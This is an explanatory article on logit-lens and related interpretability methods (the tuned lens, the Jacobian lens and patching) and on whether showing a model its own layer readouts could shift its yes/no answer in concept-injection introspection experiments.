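# Logit-lens readouts, and whether showing a language model a true one changes its yes/no answer

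## How a language model arrives at a yes or a no

A language model writes text one piece at a time, running everything written so far through a stack of layers to produce each new piece. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, skips the remaining layers and turns the internal state after any given layer into a list of words with probabilities. Researchers use it to follow how an answer forms, and sometimes the most probable word near the top of the stack differs from the answer the model gives.

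In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers, whether someone had planted a concept in its activations (its internal numerical states) a moment earlier. Someone had planted one, but the model's most likely reply was still "no". The logit lens, applied to the same computation, gave "yes" a probability close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, but the last two or three layers lowered it again.

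Suppose someone copies this table of layers and probabilities into the conversation and asks the question again. Would this accurate description of the model's own computation change its answer from "no" to "yes", or at least make "yes" more likely? No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this, so an answer has to rely on similar experiments. Judging them requires some understanding of where the "no" comes from.

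### From tokens to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. "Yes" with a capital, "yes" with a space in front of it and the Chinese 是 are all separate tokens. Theia Vogel's blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a forerunner of the Pearson-Vogel paper, therefore adds up the probabilities of five variants to get the probability of "yes" at a middle layer.

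Each token starts out as a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. Every layer then does two things to it. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward network (often called an MLP) works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector; each computes an update and adds it on. The running total at a given position is the residual stream, a way of seeing the network that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum:

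$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$.

The textbook account of what happens at the top is in Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*. After the last layer comes one extra normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned gain and offset. The unembedding matrix $U$ then turns the result into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

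$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The logit lens applies the same final steps to the residual stream of an earlier layer.

For a yes/no question only two of the logits matter much, and their difference has a simple form. It is the normalised final vector multiplied by $U_{yes} - U_{no}$, the difference between the two tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix. So the choice between the two words depends on how far the final vector points along a single direction. Nothing in the running sum deletes anything, either. If the stream favours "yes" over "no" after layer 60 and the model ends on "no", then layers 61 to 64 added something that points the other way. (Normalisation complicates the bookkeeping a little. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their sum because, for a fixed input, it comes close to a rescaling that the neighbouring parts of the network can absorb.)

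Finally, a program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.5%, random draws will produce it about once in two hundred tries, so an experimenter who reads only the replies will probably see only "no". An experimenter who reads the logits can get the 0.5% immediately. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues estimate that this is several orders of magnitude more efficient than repeated sampling.

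### Later text leaves earlier states alone

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. From the state at each position, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions. In the models discussed here, attention is causal, meaning that a position receives no information from later tokens. The model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

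The state at a position depends only on the text up to that point, so software can store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache and reuse them. When new text arrives, the model processes only the new tokens, using the cache for the rest. The code in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* works this way, feeding in each new slice of the conversation together with the cache so far.

After the model has processed the question and the words "The answer is", the experimenter takes the readout at that position and pastes in the table as further text. The table adds new positions but leaves every state from the first attempt unchanged, including the one where "yes" led at layer 60. The second answer forms at a still later position, which has its own residual stream and can draw on the stored keys and values of both the first attempt and the table.

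The two sources become available at different layers. Attention in each layer works on what the layer below produced at earlier positions, so a "yes" that first forms at layer 60 can reach later tokens only in layers 61 to 64. The same content written out as text enters at the first layer, so all 64 layers can work on it. This is probably the best mechanical reason to expect a pasted table to have an effect that the model's stored states don't. The table may still have no such effect, because whatever pushed "yes" down in the last layers the first time may do the same at the new position.

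The table's position in the prompt also affects whether its caption is accurate. If the experimenter puts the table at the front of a fresh prompt, the model computes everything after it anew, so the table describes an earlier run that had no table in it. The numbers are still right for that run, but a caption such as "your layers on this prompt" would be wrong. The experimenter can avoid this problem by appending the table after the states it describes, though even then no table can describe the answer it is about to influence.

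### Changing a state from outside

Taking a readout does not change the model's run. To test whether a state affects the answer, researchers alter it, and two methods appear repeatedly in the literature.

One intervention is to add a vector to the residual stream at chosen layers, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector usually comes from comparing activations on different prompts. To get one for "cat", Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared activations on prompts that ask the model to talk about cats with activations on prompts that ask it to talk about anything. They added such vectors in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed them before asking the question. The vector's effect persists after removal because the cache still holds keys and values computed while it was present. The procedure is called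 concept injection when the experimenter then asks whether the model notices.

The other method is patching. The experimenter runs a model on two different inputs and copies the state at some layer and position from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied state contained something the answer depended on. Vogel's post reports a related experiment that transferred a whole cache instead of a single state. A fine-tuned variant of the Qwen model processed the opening exchange, and the original model continued from the variant's cache. The probability of "yes" to the question about an injected thought rose from 0.150% to 0.861%.

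A narrower swap replaces a single component of the state. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer of work at Anthropic, describes asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced the model's internal "spider" component with "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps often fail. In a systematic test with countries and facts about them, a swap at ordinary strength gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee control over it.

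Pasting a table into the prompt is a much weaker intervention than patching. A patch puts the whole vector, or an exact component of it, where the next layer will use it. The table gives the model only a few words and their probabilities, which it must process like any other text.

### Measuring movement near zero

Percentages are a poor ruler for a model that is almost certain of its "no". This literature is easier to follow in yes/no log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(yes) divided by P(no). Zero means that the two words are equally likely, and negative values favour "no". Because the softmax total cancels in the division, the log-odds are simply the difference between the two logits:

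$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = z_{yes} - z_{no}$$

(Where several spellings count as "yes", one adds up their probabilities before dividing.)

In Vogel's trials, injecting "cat" with a bare prompt moved P(yes) from 0.150% to 0.522%. This multiplied the odds by about three and a half, a shift of roughly 1.25 in log-odds. A move from 20% to 47% is about the same shift in log-odds, although it looks much larger as a change in probability. The table shows both moves alongside other results from the same post. The "document" is a passage arguing that language models can introspect, meaning they can detect and report their own internal states.

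| Change | P(yes) | Percentage points | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" injected, no document | 0.150% → 0.522% | +0.37 | −6.50 → −5.25 | +1.25 |
| Invented comparison | 20% → 47% | +27 | −1.39 → −0.12 | +1.27 |
| "Bread" injected, no document | 0.150% → 0.193% | +0.04 | −6.50 → −6.25 | +0.25 |
| Document added, nothing injected | 0.150% → 0.757% | +0.61 | −6.50 → −4.88 | +1.62 |
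| "Cat" injected, document present | 0.757% → 53.1% | +52.4 | −4.88 → +0.13 | +5.00 |

The effect in the fourth row is the hardest to see in percentages. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe the corresponding change in their data as "only a 0.6% increase in false positives". That is fair if the concern is false alarms, since the model still answers "no" more than 99 times in 100. But it understates the document's effect on the log-odds, which the document alone moved further than the "cat" injection alone did.

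The log-odds also measure how far the model is from changing its answer. The most likely answer flips when they cross zero, which from −6.5 requires multiplying the odds by about 665. A pasted table could have a repeatable effect of +1.25 and never change the reply that a user sees. A readout can therefore "change the answer" by flipping it or only by shifting the log-odds, and an experiment that counts replies can miss a shift that doesn't cause a flip.

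*Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of injection experiments on open models, likewise recommends comparing logit differences rather than rates of answers. It also attributes the size of the shifts to how confident the model was in its yes or no beforehand, so log-odds do not make prompts with different starting points fully comparable. Within rounding, the log-odds from Vogel's "cat" and "bread" trials are all multiples of 0.125, which suggests that the software stored the logits in a coarse 16-bit format. If so, the "bread" effect would be twice the smallest change the measurement could register.

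### What "readout alone" means

The document had an effect even when nothing was injected. A prompt can give a model several kinds of help at once, so anyone testing a pasted table needs to separate three of them.

A general claim is about how language models work. The document in the Qwen experiments is an example. It explains that attention gives later tokens access to earlier internal states, and it quotes the abstract of an Anthropic study in which Claude models sometimes identified injected concepts. All of that could be true even if nothing had happened in the current conversation.

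A readout is a measurement taken inside this model during the current run. It might show, for example, that at layer 60, at the position after "The answer is", the lens gave "yes" a probability of 98%. The Qwen prompts include a similar statement about the current run, "A concept has been injected into this message and the next, prefilled message", but it describes what the experimenter did rather than a measurement of the model's internals.

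The Qwen prompts ask the model to begin its reply with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", which fixes the form of the answer but leaves the choice open. If the prompt instead said "Answer in line with the table", a "yes" would show that the model can read a table and follow instructions.

"Readout alone" means that the experimenter adds the table without making a general claim about introspection or saying which answer to give. The experimenter compares two prompts that ask the same yes-or-no question in the same words and differ only in the table. The table also needs a short label giving the layer, the position and what the numbers are. The point at which a longer label becomes a general claim about how models work is a judgement call, so the cleanest design keeps the label to one line.

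## The logit lens of 2020 and how to read its table

The conventions for laying out and labelling a logit-lens table come largely from a blog post about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In August 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked in *interpreting GPT* what the model's last step would produce if applied to the earlier layers.

The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers at each position. A single matrix turns tokens into starting vectors and, transposed, turns final vectors into logits. Because both ends of the network use this matrix, nostalgebraist also used it to translate the vectors in between into words, and for most layers those words made sense.

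### GPT-2, layer by layer

For the main example, nostalgebraist ran the model on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and drew a grid with one column per token and, to save space, one row for every other layer. Each cell contains the token with the highest logit, and its colour shows the size of that logit. An outline marks the cells whose token matches the model's final prediction.

The lowest rows sometimes contain nonsense. Higher rows show words that fit the grammar or the style, and then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". The rows converge on the model's output, which may be wrong. After "model with 175", the guess changes from "million" to a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion".

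A grid of top guesses doesn't show how close the other candidates were, so nostalgebraist drew a second grid showing how highly each layer ranks the model's final top guess. In most columns, the middle layers had already narrowed the options to a few candidates, and the later layers mainly settled their order.

Some answers appeared much later. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated "when people say", leaving GPT-2 to supply the last word. It correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in that column until the last layers. In the column where "plasma" first occurred, however, nostalgebraist found that the word had kept an unusually high rank. A single column can therefore give little sign of information that the model holds at another position and retrieves late.

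nostalgebraist had doubts about what the grids meant. The expectation was that early layers would resemble the input, late layers would resemble the output, and the change between them would be gradual, but the readout after the very first layer already looked more like the output than the input. nostalgebraist made this comparison using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. Two readers objected that it isn't a true distance and suggested measuring from the input as well. The jump after the first layer was much smaller when measured that way, and input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of roughly 50,000. nostalgebraist also warns that the activations probably contain information that no list of next words can display.

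In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook covering models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and the open GPT-Neo family. A commenter in the forum thread *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* describes the notebook's lens as decent on GPT-2 models of various sizes but basically useless on GPT-Neo, where it produced extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. nostalgebraist therefore tried a variant that runs the intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding it. Another commenter in the thread thought this solved the problem, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the variant only partially successful. The lens therefore needs to be checked on each new model.

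### The formula and its two assumptions

For one layer and one position, the logit lens is

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Wang (2025) gives it in essentially this form in *LogitLens4LLMs*, a toolkit that extends the method to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. In the small open model Gemma-3-4B, the state $h_\ell$ is a list of 2,560 numbers.

Norm is the model's final normalisation. Each layer also normalises its own input, but *TriLens* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, specifies that the lens always uses the final one. Many recent models, including the Qwen and Llama families, use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, without subtracting the mean.

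The unembedding matrix $W_U$ (the $U$ of the previous section) and softmax then turn the normalised state into probabilities, just as they do after the last layer. The procedure needs no training and adds no parameters to the model. Implementations can differ. For example, nostalgebraist's original plots used the normalised state before the learned gain and offset were applied, so they don't follow the formula exactly.

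Belrose and colleagues derive the lens from the model's full computation. If $\Delta_k$ stands for everything layer $k$ adds to the stream, the model's real output is

$$p_{\text{final}} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta_k\Big)\right)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. After the last layer there is nothing left to drop, so the bottom line of a correct table must match the model's actual prediction. This is an easy test for anyone who writes the code.

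For every layer before the last, the lens decodes the state as if the remaining layers added nothing. They always add something, so each readout describes a hypothetical shortened model. Belrose and colleagues point out that replacing the later layers' contribution with zero is somewhat arbitrary. If those layers add a sizeable vector on average, the output step may depend on it, and a state without it may decode into nonsense.

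The lens also assumes that all layers use the final layer's coordinates. nostalgebraist illustrates the problem with an imaginary model in which each layer first rotates the residual stream. Such a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes and lose no information, but its intermediate vectors would make no sense when decoded into output tokens.

The post gives two reasons why real models mostly avoid this. Each layer adds to the vector, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing for training to produce. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is smaller for many small changes than for one large change. A change of size 1 in a single layer has a penalty of $1^2 = 1$, whereas four changes of size 1/4 have a total penalty of $4 \times 1/16 = 1/4$. nostalgebraist found this a good explanation for the smooth change across layers,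 but not for the sudden disappearance of the input.

Normalisation divides the state by its own size, so doubling every number in $h_\ell$ leaves the readout practically unchanged. A row therefore reflects the state's direction but not its length. The longer the state, the larger the update later layers need to reverse the readout, so two layers can both give "yes" 90% even though one would take a much larger update to reverse than the other.

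### A toy table

Suppose a model's vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "cat", and someone reads its state at two intermediate layers and at the end. In the first row, the exponentials of the logits are 2.72, 20.09 and 1. They add up to about 23.8, so the probability of "yes" is 2.72/23.8, or about 11%.

| Layer | Logits (yes, no, cat) | P(yes) | P(no) | P(cat) | Yes/no log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
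| Earlier | (1, 3, 0) | 11% | 84% | 4% | −2 |
| Later | (4, 2, 0) | 87% | 12% | 2% | +2 |
| Final | (0, 5, 0) | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | −5 |

The model answers "no", and only the last row gives the probabilities of its answer. The middle row shows that the output step, applied at that point, would have favoured "yes" by 2 in log-odds. Later layers then moved the log-odds by −7. These figures are arithmetic on the model's own state, so accepting them requires no view about what the model "thinks".

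The output probabilities don't establish that the last layers suppressed "yes". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (4, 9, 4) gives the same probabilities as (0, 5, 0), and in the first version "yes" kept its 4 while "no" rose sharply. A fall in "yes" relative to "no" is the same thing as a rise in "no" relative to "yes". Relative to a third word, such as "cat", "yes" fell by 4 and "no" rose by 3, but a different reference word might divide the change differently.

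The table ranks candidates for the next word after "The answer is". The program that picks the model's reply never draws from a middle layer, so the 87% is not the share of replies in which the model would say "yes". The state may also contain more about cats than the 2% for "cat" suggests, because "cat" would be an odd next word here even if a researcher had just injected the concept.

The table also doesn't show whether the "yes" in the middle row had any effect. Finding out requires an intervention such as patching. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), whose *MicroLens* viewer lets users read and edit such grids, warn that a readable word may play no part in the computation and that the grid may miss words that do.

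### Choices behind a printed table

The toy table has one column of states because it covers one position. A real model computes a prediction at every position, so a full readout is a grid. The grid confused several of the thirteen philosophy graduate students who tried the technique in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for non-experts, at a workshop run by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026). Each column is usually labelled with the token the model has just read, but its cells contain predictions of the next token.

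In a yes/no experiment, the relevant column is the last one before the answer, such as "is" in "The answer is". A space at the end of the prompt changes which token comes next. In a pilot of the tool, two of ten participants lost confidence in it after trailing spaces produced misleading output. Longer answers are also harder to read from the table because each cell holds only one token, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum". "Yes" and "no" are convenient partly because each fits in one token.

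Sources number layers differently. nostalgebraist numbers GPT-2's layers from 0 to 47, and *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) also calls the first layer 0. In *MicroLens*, row 0 is the input before any layer has acted, so row 1 corresponds to layer 0 in the other two. "Layer 60" can therefore mean the state after 60 layers or after 61. In the Qwen experiments, the last two or three layers lower "yes", so a mistake of one layer could noticeably change the readout.

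Some authors leave out the early rows. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, reads only the last ten layers, because training doesn't prepare intermediate states for the output step, and the probabilities read from them can be poorly calibrated. *TriLens* applies the lens to the whole stream and also to the separate updates from attention and the MLP. If "yes" leads in a table of updates, that component pushed towards "yes", but the stream as a whole may still favour "no".

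Then there is the question of what to put in each cell. The usual heatmap, according to Lincroft and colleagues, combines the most probable token with one number, which can be its probability, a rank or the entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_v p_\ell(v)\,\ln p_\ell(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely, which for three words is about 1.10. Applied to the toy example, the usual measures give quite different impressions of the same run:

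| Layer | Top token | Rank of "yes" | Entropy | KL divergence from the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | no | 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Later | yes | 1 | 0.44 | 2.06 |
| Final | no | 2 (tied with "cat") | 0.08 | 0 |

Entropy falls steadily from row to row and doesn't show that the leading word changed twice. The KL divergence sets the middle row apart but doesn't show which word caused the difference. The rank identifies the word but can't distinguish a lead of 51% to 49% from one of 99% to 1%. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses another measure, whether a given word is in the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, "yes" is in the set in the first two toy rows but not in the last.

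These choices matter for a table pasted into a prompt. Every column above is a true readout, but the entropies alone would not show a model that "yes" had been ahead.

Saving the full distribution avoids such losses, but it takes a lot of space when the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* keeps the 256 most probable tokens for each layer and rescales their probabilities to add up to one before computing the entropy. For the KL divergence, it gives missing tokens a floor value of one in a billion. That may be fine for studying broad trends, but for a yes/no question it would leave a gap at every layer where "yes" ranked below 256th, and log-odds computed from the floor value would reflect the choice of floor rather than the model's state.

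Spelling variants can change which answer looks more probable. Suppose a layer gives "no" a probability of 30%, gives "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space 20% each, and spreads the remaining 10% over unrelated words. A top-token table shows "no", although the three versions of "yes" total 60%. Adding up the variants' probabilities avoids this, but it has to be done for "no" as well as "yes", or the comparison will be biased towards "yes".

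Including other languages takes more judgement. The Chinese 是 can mean "yes", but it also means "is". If the prompt ends with "The answer is", a high probability for 是 might come from the word "is" instead of from an affirmative answer. A good table would list the variants separately before adding them up.

### The spider in Gemma

A published example from a recent open model comes from the explainer *J-Space*, which applies the logit lens to Gemma-3-4b-pt, a model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with the number of legs, the model has to get from the webs to a spider and from the spider to eight. The original figure lists the eight highest-scoring next tokens at each layer from 15 to 30, with colours for how far each logit lies below the top one. The explainer picks out these words:

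| Part of the figure | Words among the top eight |
|---|---|
| Lower layers | "been", "not", "a" |
| After layer 26 | "spider", "legs" |
| Layer 29 | "eight" |

The words in the lower rows often follow "has" in almost any sentence. "Has been", "has not" and "has a" are all grammatical, and none depends on which animal spins webs. These words resemble the shallow guesses that nostalgebraist found in GPT-2.

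"Spider" and "legs" are more surprising, because neither is a natural next word. "The animal that spins webs has spider" isn't a sentence. The lens ranks them as candidates for the next token, but they look more like concepts the model uses to work out the answer. A logit-lens table can thus mix possible replies with related concepts without marking which is which. A "yes" in a middle layer could also be either one.

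"Eight" appears at layer 29, and it does continue the sentence. The figure stops at layer 30, so it doesn't include the row that would match the model's output. We also can't tell from it when the model first identified the animal. The Jacobian lens, a later method that corrects for the average effect of the remaining layers, has "spiders" in its list at layer 21 on the same prompt.

The model plausibly reasons in two steps, first the spider and then the number, but the top-to-bottom order of the table's rows is weak evidence for this. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that require several such steps and found that the final answer, at the last position, often becomes decodable as early as the intermediate facts at the subject's position, or earlier. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared before the first intermediate fact in every setting tested.

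The figure also covers only the position after "has", and the computation that matters may happen at another position. Zahedi and colleagues studied a similar task in the instruction-tuned version of the same Gemma model, which had to name the capital of the state or country containing a given city. The state or country was readable at the city's own token from as early as layer 7, and swapping it there could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases. It was also readable at the answer position, but their edits indicated that the model didn't use it there. "Spider" in the last column may likewise be left over from a step Gemma completed at an earlier word. The spider-to-ant swap was an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show whether Gemma uses "spider" at the position after "has".

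## Does the table show what the layer holds? Tests from 2023 to 2026

A logit-lens table can mislead in three ways, and each needs its own test. The code may contain an error, such as the wrong normalisation or a mislabelled layer. Even if the code is correct, the listed words may poorly describe the information in the layer. Or the words may describe that information well, while later layers don't use it.

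Calling a readout true means only that it has passed the first of these tests, so it was computed correctly from the model's own activations on the run it describes.

### Yes/no readouts on ordinary questions

BoolQ is a dataset of short passages, each with a yes-or-no question. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used it to study when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They asked five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer 500 of these questions with "true" or "false", and computed the log-odds of the two words after every layer.

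The lowest row of their readouts is correct but contains no information about the question. Before any layer has acted, the state at the last position is just the starting vector of the last token. In a chat prompt, that token is a marker that opens the model's turn, so it is the same for every question. Even so, all five models leaned substantially towards one of the two words in this row, and the direction and size of the lean varied by model. Chlenski and colleagues advise treating the row as a baseline rather than a prediction.

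The layers just above it have the opposite problem, because they contain information that the readout barely shows. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far the state moved at each layer, and how much of that movement changed the true/false log-odds. The state moved within the first tenth of the layers, and the distance then stayed roughly level. The log-odds changed by about 0.05 to 0.1 in the first half of the model, then by ten to a hundred times as much in the last 30% of layers. Some of the early movement may only reflect the shorter prompt. Still, someone reading only the log-odds would think the missing sentence hardly mattered until the late layers.

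In all five models, the lens's full distribution came close to the final output (a KL divergence of at most 0.1) only in the last one to three layers. Large changes near the final layer are therefore common on ordinary questions. The late fall of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B needs to be compared with what the same layers do when nobody has injected a concept.

### Correcting the lens with training

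In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works poorly on some models. On BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word was often the last token the model had read, in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for the passage they tried.

They also measured the lens's bias, a subtler fault. Over a large sample of text, they averaged the probability that the lens gives each token at some layer, then did the same for the model's final output. If the lens is unbiased, the two averages match for every token, even if its individual predictions are poor. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

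A bias of this kind could easily produce a misleading "yes". Suppose that at some layer the lens favours "yes" by an average of 2 in log-odds, whatever the question. A reading of +2 is then no evidence of a "yes" specific to this question, and a reading of +3 is only 1 above the average. Belrose and colleagues conclude more generally that the rows of a biased table don't trace a belief responding to evidence. An observer shouldn't be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move, but anyone who knew the lens's bias could predict how its early rows would tend to change.

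One problem is that the layers don't share one set of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compared how the numbers in the state vary together (their covariance) at different layers, and found that the covariance differs more between layers that are further apart. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Once the researchers removed them, the covariance changed smoothly from layer to layer. However, it often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes.

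Their remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts the state before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for what the remaining layers add on average, where the logit lens puts zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training starts with a matrix that changes nothing, so the tuned lens begins as the ordinary logit lens. It then adjusts both parts to minimise

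$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\right)\right]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. A lens trained to match the correct answer might learn to work out answers that the model never reached. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

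The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions had consistently lower perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words a predictor is choosing between). A lens trained on a base model also worked well on a chat model made from it. When Belrose and colleagues used a LLaMA lens on the chat model Vicuna, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This helps with yes/no experiments, which mostly use chat models.

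A lens with lower perplexity predicts the final output better, but it doesn't necessarily describe the layer better. Suppose the last layers regularly turn a certain kind of state from "yes" into "no". Training then pushes the tuned lens to give "no" for that state at layer 60, while the logit lens could still show "yes". Both tables would be correct, because the tuned lens predicts the final output and the logit lens shows what the model would output if the run stopped at layer 60.

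The tuned lens can still show an answer that the model later abandons. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models a classification task preceded by worked examples with wrong labels. Accuracy read through the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The models apparently had better answers at intermediate layers than the ones they gave.

### Erasing what the lens relies on

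A state may contain many patterns that predict the output without helping to produce it, so better forecasts don't establish that the lens picks up the same features as the model. Belrose and colleagues tested whether it does with a procedure they call causal basis extraction.

The researchers first search for the direction in the residual stream that most affects the lens's output. They score each candidate by replacing the state's component along that direction with its average over the dataset and measuring how much the lens's output changes. After finding the best direction, they look for the next best among those at right angles to it, and so on. They then erase the same directions from the model's own state, one at a time, let the remaining layers run, and measure the change in the model's real output.

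At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rankings of directions by their influence on the lens and on the model agreed closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical order). No direction strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. Every direction tested affected the model at least slightly, including those that barely affected the lens.

A related test checked whether the lens and the model react in the same way. The researchers replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another, randomly chosen text, then compared the change in the lens's distribution with the change in the model's final distribution. The two changes matched better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

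These results are fairly strong evidence that the tuned lens draws on features the model uses. But they are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show whether a particular "yes" on a particular prompt had any effect.

### Do other methods find the same answer?

Patchscopes, another decoding method, copies a state into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there, so the model's own layers do the decoding. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the logit lens on step-by-step reasoning, checking at each step of the models' written solutions whether the correct answer was already readable. For the logit lens, the main criterion was a probability above 30%.

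Across 8,864 steps from three models and seven benchmarks, Patchscopes and the logit lens agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't. Only the logit lens found it in 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at final layers, so Li and colleagues call the lens conservative.

The 0.0% offers limited reassurance, because a lens that never found anything at middle layers would also score 0.0%. For most of the configurations tested in Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13% of layers, so there may have been little for the lens to find at middle layers. The next token in the middle of a solution is also usually the start of another step, so a model could hold the answer for later without the lens ranking it highly. This mismatch between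 the next token and the answer should matter much less for a question that ends in "The answer is".

Li and colleagues also trained tuned lenses, which agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of classifications in four combinations of model and benchmark. But they used only 30 problems for training, and a correction matrix for a model of this size has millions of entries. The agreement may be this high partly because the lenses had too little data to learn much of a correction.

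BoolQ is a closer match to a yes/no experiment. Chlenski and colleagues trained tuned lenses on separate BoolQ questions, then repeated their analysis on 100 new ones. The choice of lens did not seem to affect their results significantly. They describe the check as exploratory, since it used one random seed and only some of the layers. Their main results also concern how well different models agree, and two lenses could give similar agreement even if they showed an answer first appearing at different layers.

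Any of these methods might detect the type of word that a question calls for rather than the model's answer. Zahedi and colleagues controlled for this by also looking for a plausible wrong answer. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it to think step by step and examined its states at the question, before it had written any reasoning. For factual questions that the model went on to answer correctly, the logit lens ranked the right answer first somewhere in the question in 89% of cases, and the wrong alternative in at most 5%. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer ranked first in only 7% of cases, less often than the wrong one.

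A yes/no table needs the same comparison, since both words fit equally well after "The answer is". If "yes" leads at layer 60 on questions where the right answer is plainly "no", we can learn little from its lead on the question of interest.

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns which states go with which outputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how a small change to a state affects the output. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, found "spiders" in Gemma at an earlier layer than the logit lens did.

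Suppose someone nudges the state at layer $\ell$ by a small vector $\delta$. The final state then moves by roughly a matrix times $\delta$. This matrix is the Jacobian, which contains the rate at which each number in the final state changes with each number in the earlier one. Because every layer adds its update $\Delta_k$ to the stream, the Jacobian at a single position has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial \Delta_k}{\partial h_\ell}$$

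The identity matrix $I$ represents the nudge itself, which passes through the residual stream unchanged. The logit lens keeps $I$ and drops the sum, which contains the later layers' responses to the nudge.

The J-lens includes the responses as well. Attention also lets a state affect later positions in the text, and the J-lens takes those effects into account. The exact Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the method uses an average over many prompts and positions, $J_\ell$. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gives the resulting readout as

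$$p^J_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

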